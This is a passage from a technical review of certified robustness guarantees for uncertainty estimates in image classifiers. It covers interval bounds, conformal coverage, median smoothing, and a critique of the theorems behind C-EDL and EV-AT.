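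Such a bound has no sampling error, but the ranges widen with every layer because the calculation ignores how units depend on each other. Däubener and colleagues note that useful interval guarantees require a different training objective, which lowers accuracy on clean images. In their view, models with such guarantees are still less accurate than models with statistical guarantees.

Conformal prediction sets can also have guaranteed coverage, which here means the share of sets that contain the right class, not the share of inputs that a model answers. Suppose a class enters the set if its score (one minus its probability) is at most 0.7, and on clean images this includes the right class 90% of the time. If a certificate proves that no attack within the radius can raise a score by more than 0.15, a threshold of 0.85 keeps coverage at 90% or higher under attack. The guarantee is an average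 over images, and it does not limit the size of the sets, so even useless sets that always contain every class would meet it.

| What the certificate bounds | What cannot happen within the radius | What still can |
|---|---|---|
| Class vote | the predicted class changes | uncertainty rises or falls |
| Median of an uncertainty score | the score leaves its interval | the class changes |
| First abstention radius | the system loses its confident answer | nothing, but the answer may be wrong |
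| Second abstention radius | the system confidently switches class | it abstains |
| Interval bound around an OOD input | the model becomes confident | familiar inputs look unfamiliar |
| Calibration error | the error over a dataset exceeds a limit | single confidences change |
| Conformal coverage | too many sets miss the right class | the sets become very large |

### Two theorems that are not certificates

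Barker and colleagues list theoretical guarantees on the robustness of their conflict measure among the contributions of C-EDL. Their Theorem 1 makes three statements about the conflict score C:

- C lies between 0 and 1.
- It approaches 0 only if all the transformed views give identical parameters concentrated on one class.
- It never falls when either kind of conflict grows, as long as λ is at most 1/2.

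These are properties of a formula and involve no perturbation or radius, so they do not limit how far an attack can lower the conflict between views or raise the evidence within them. If an attack produces the same confident error in every view, C stays close to zero, which is consistent with the theorem.

The statements about the range and growth of C also require C_intra to be at most 1, which its formula does not ensure. With three views, C_intra can reach about 1.41. Views of (1000,1000,1000), (1,1,1) and (1,1,1) come close to this value and give a C of 1.11 when β = 1 and λ = 0. At λ = 1/2, the slope of C with respect to C_intra is 1 − C_intra, so once C_intra exceeds 1, more disagreement lowers C. This gap in the already limited guarantee may rarely matter on real images.

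C-EDL could still be certified with median smoothing, which works on any function. An operator would treat all of C-EDL as one function and take the median of its final u over noisy copies of the input. With five views for each of 1,000 copies, each input would need 5,000 passes.

The lemma behind EV-AT covers attacks, but it gives a certificate only if the drift ρ has a proven upper limit, which EV-AT's training does not provide. A Lipschitz bound, which caps how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, can provide that limit. If no log-parameter can change by more than 0.4 per unit of L2 distance, an attack of length 0.5 has a ρ of at most 0.2, and the lemma's limits on S and the class probabilities follow. Networks built to satisfy such a bound are less flexible, and Däubener and colleagues note that this often lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

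Median smoothing could provide the limit without retraining. The operator would smooth each log-parameter separately and set ρ to the largest distance from any median to either end of its interval. The lemma would then apply to the smoothed parameters. All the intervals must hold at once, so with ten classes and an overall confidence of 99.9%, each class's interval needs a confidence of 99.99%.
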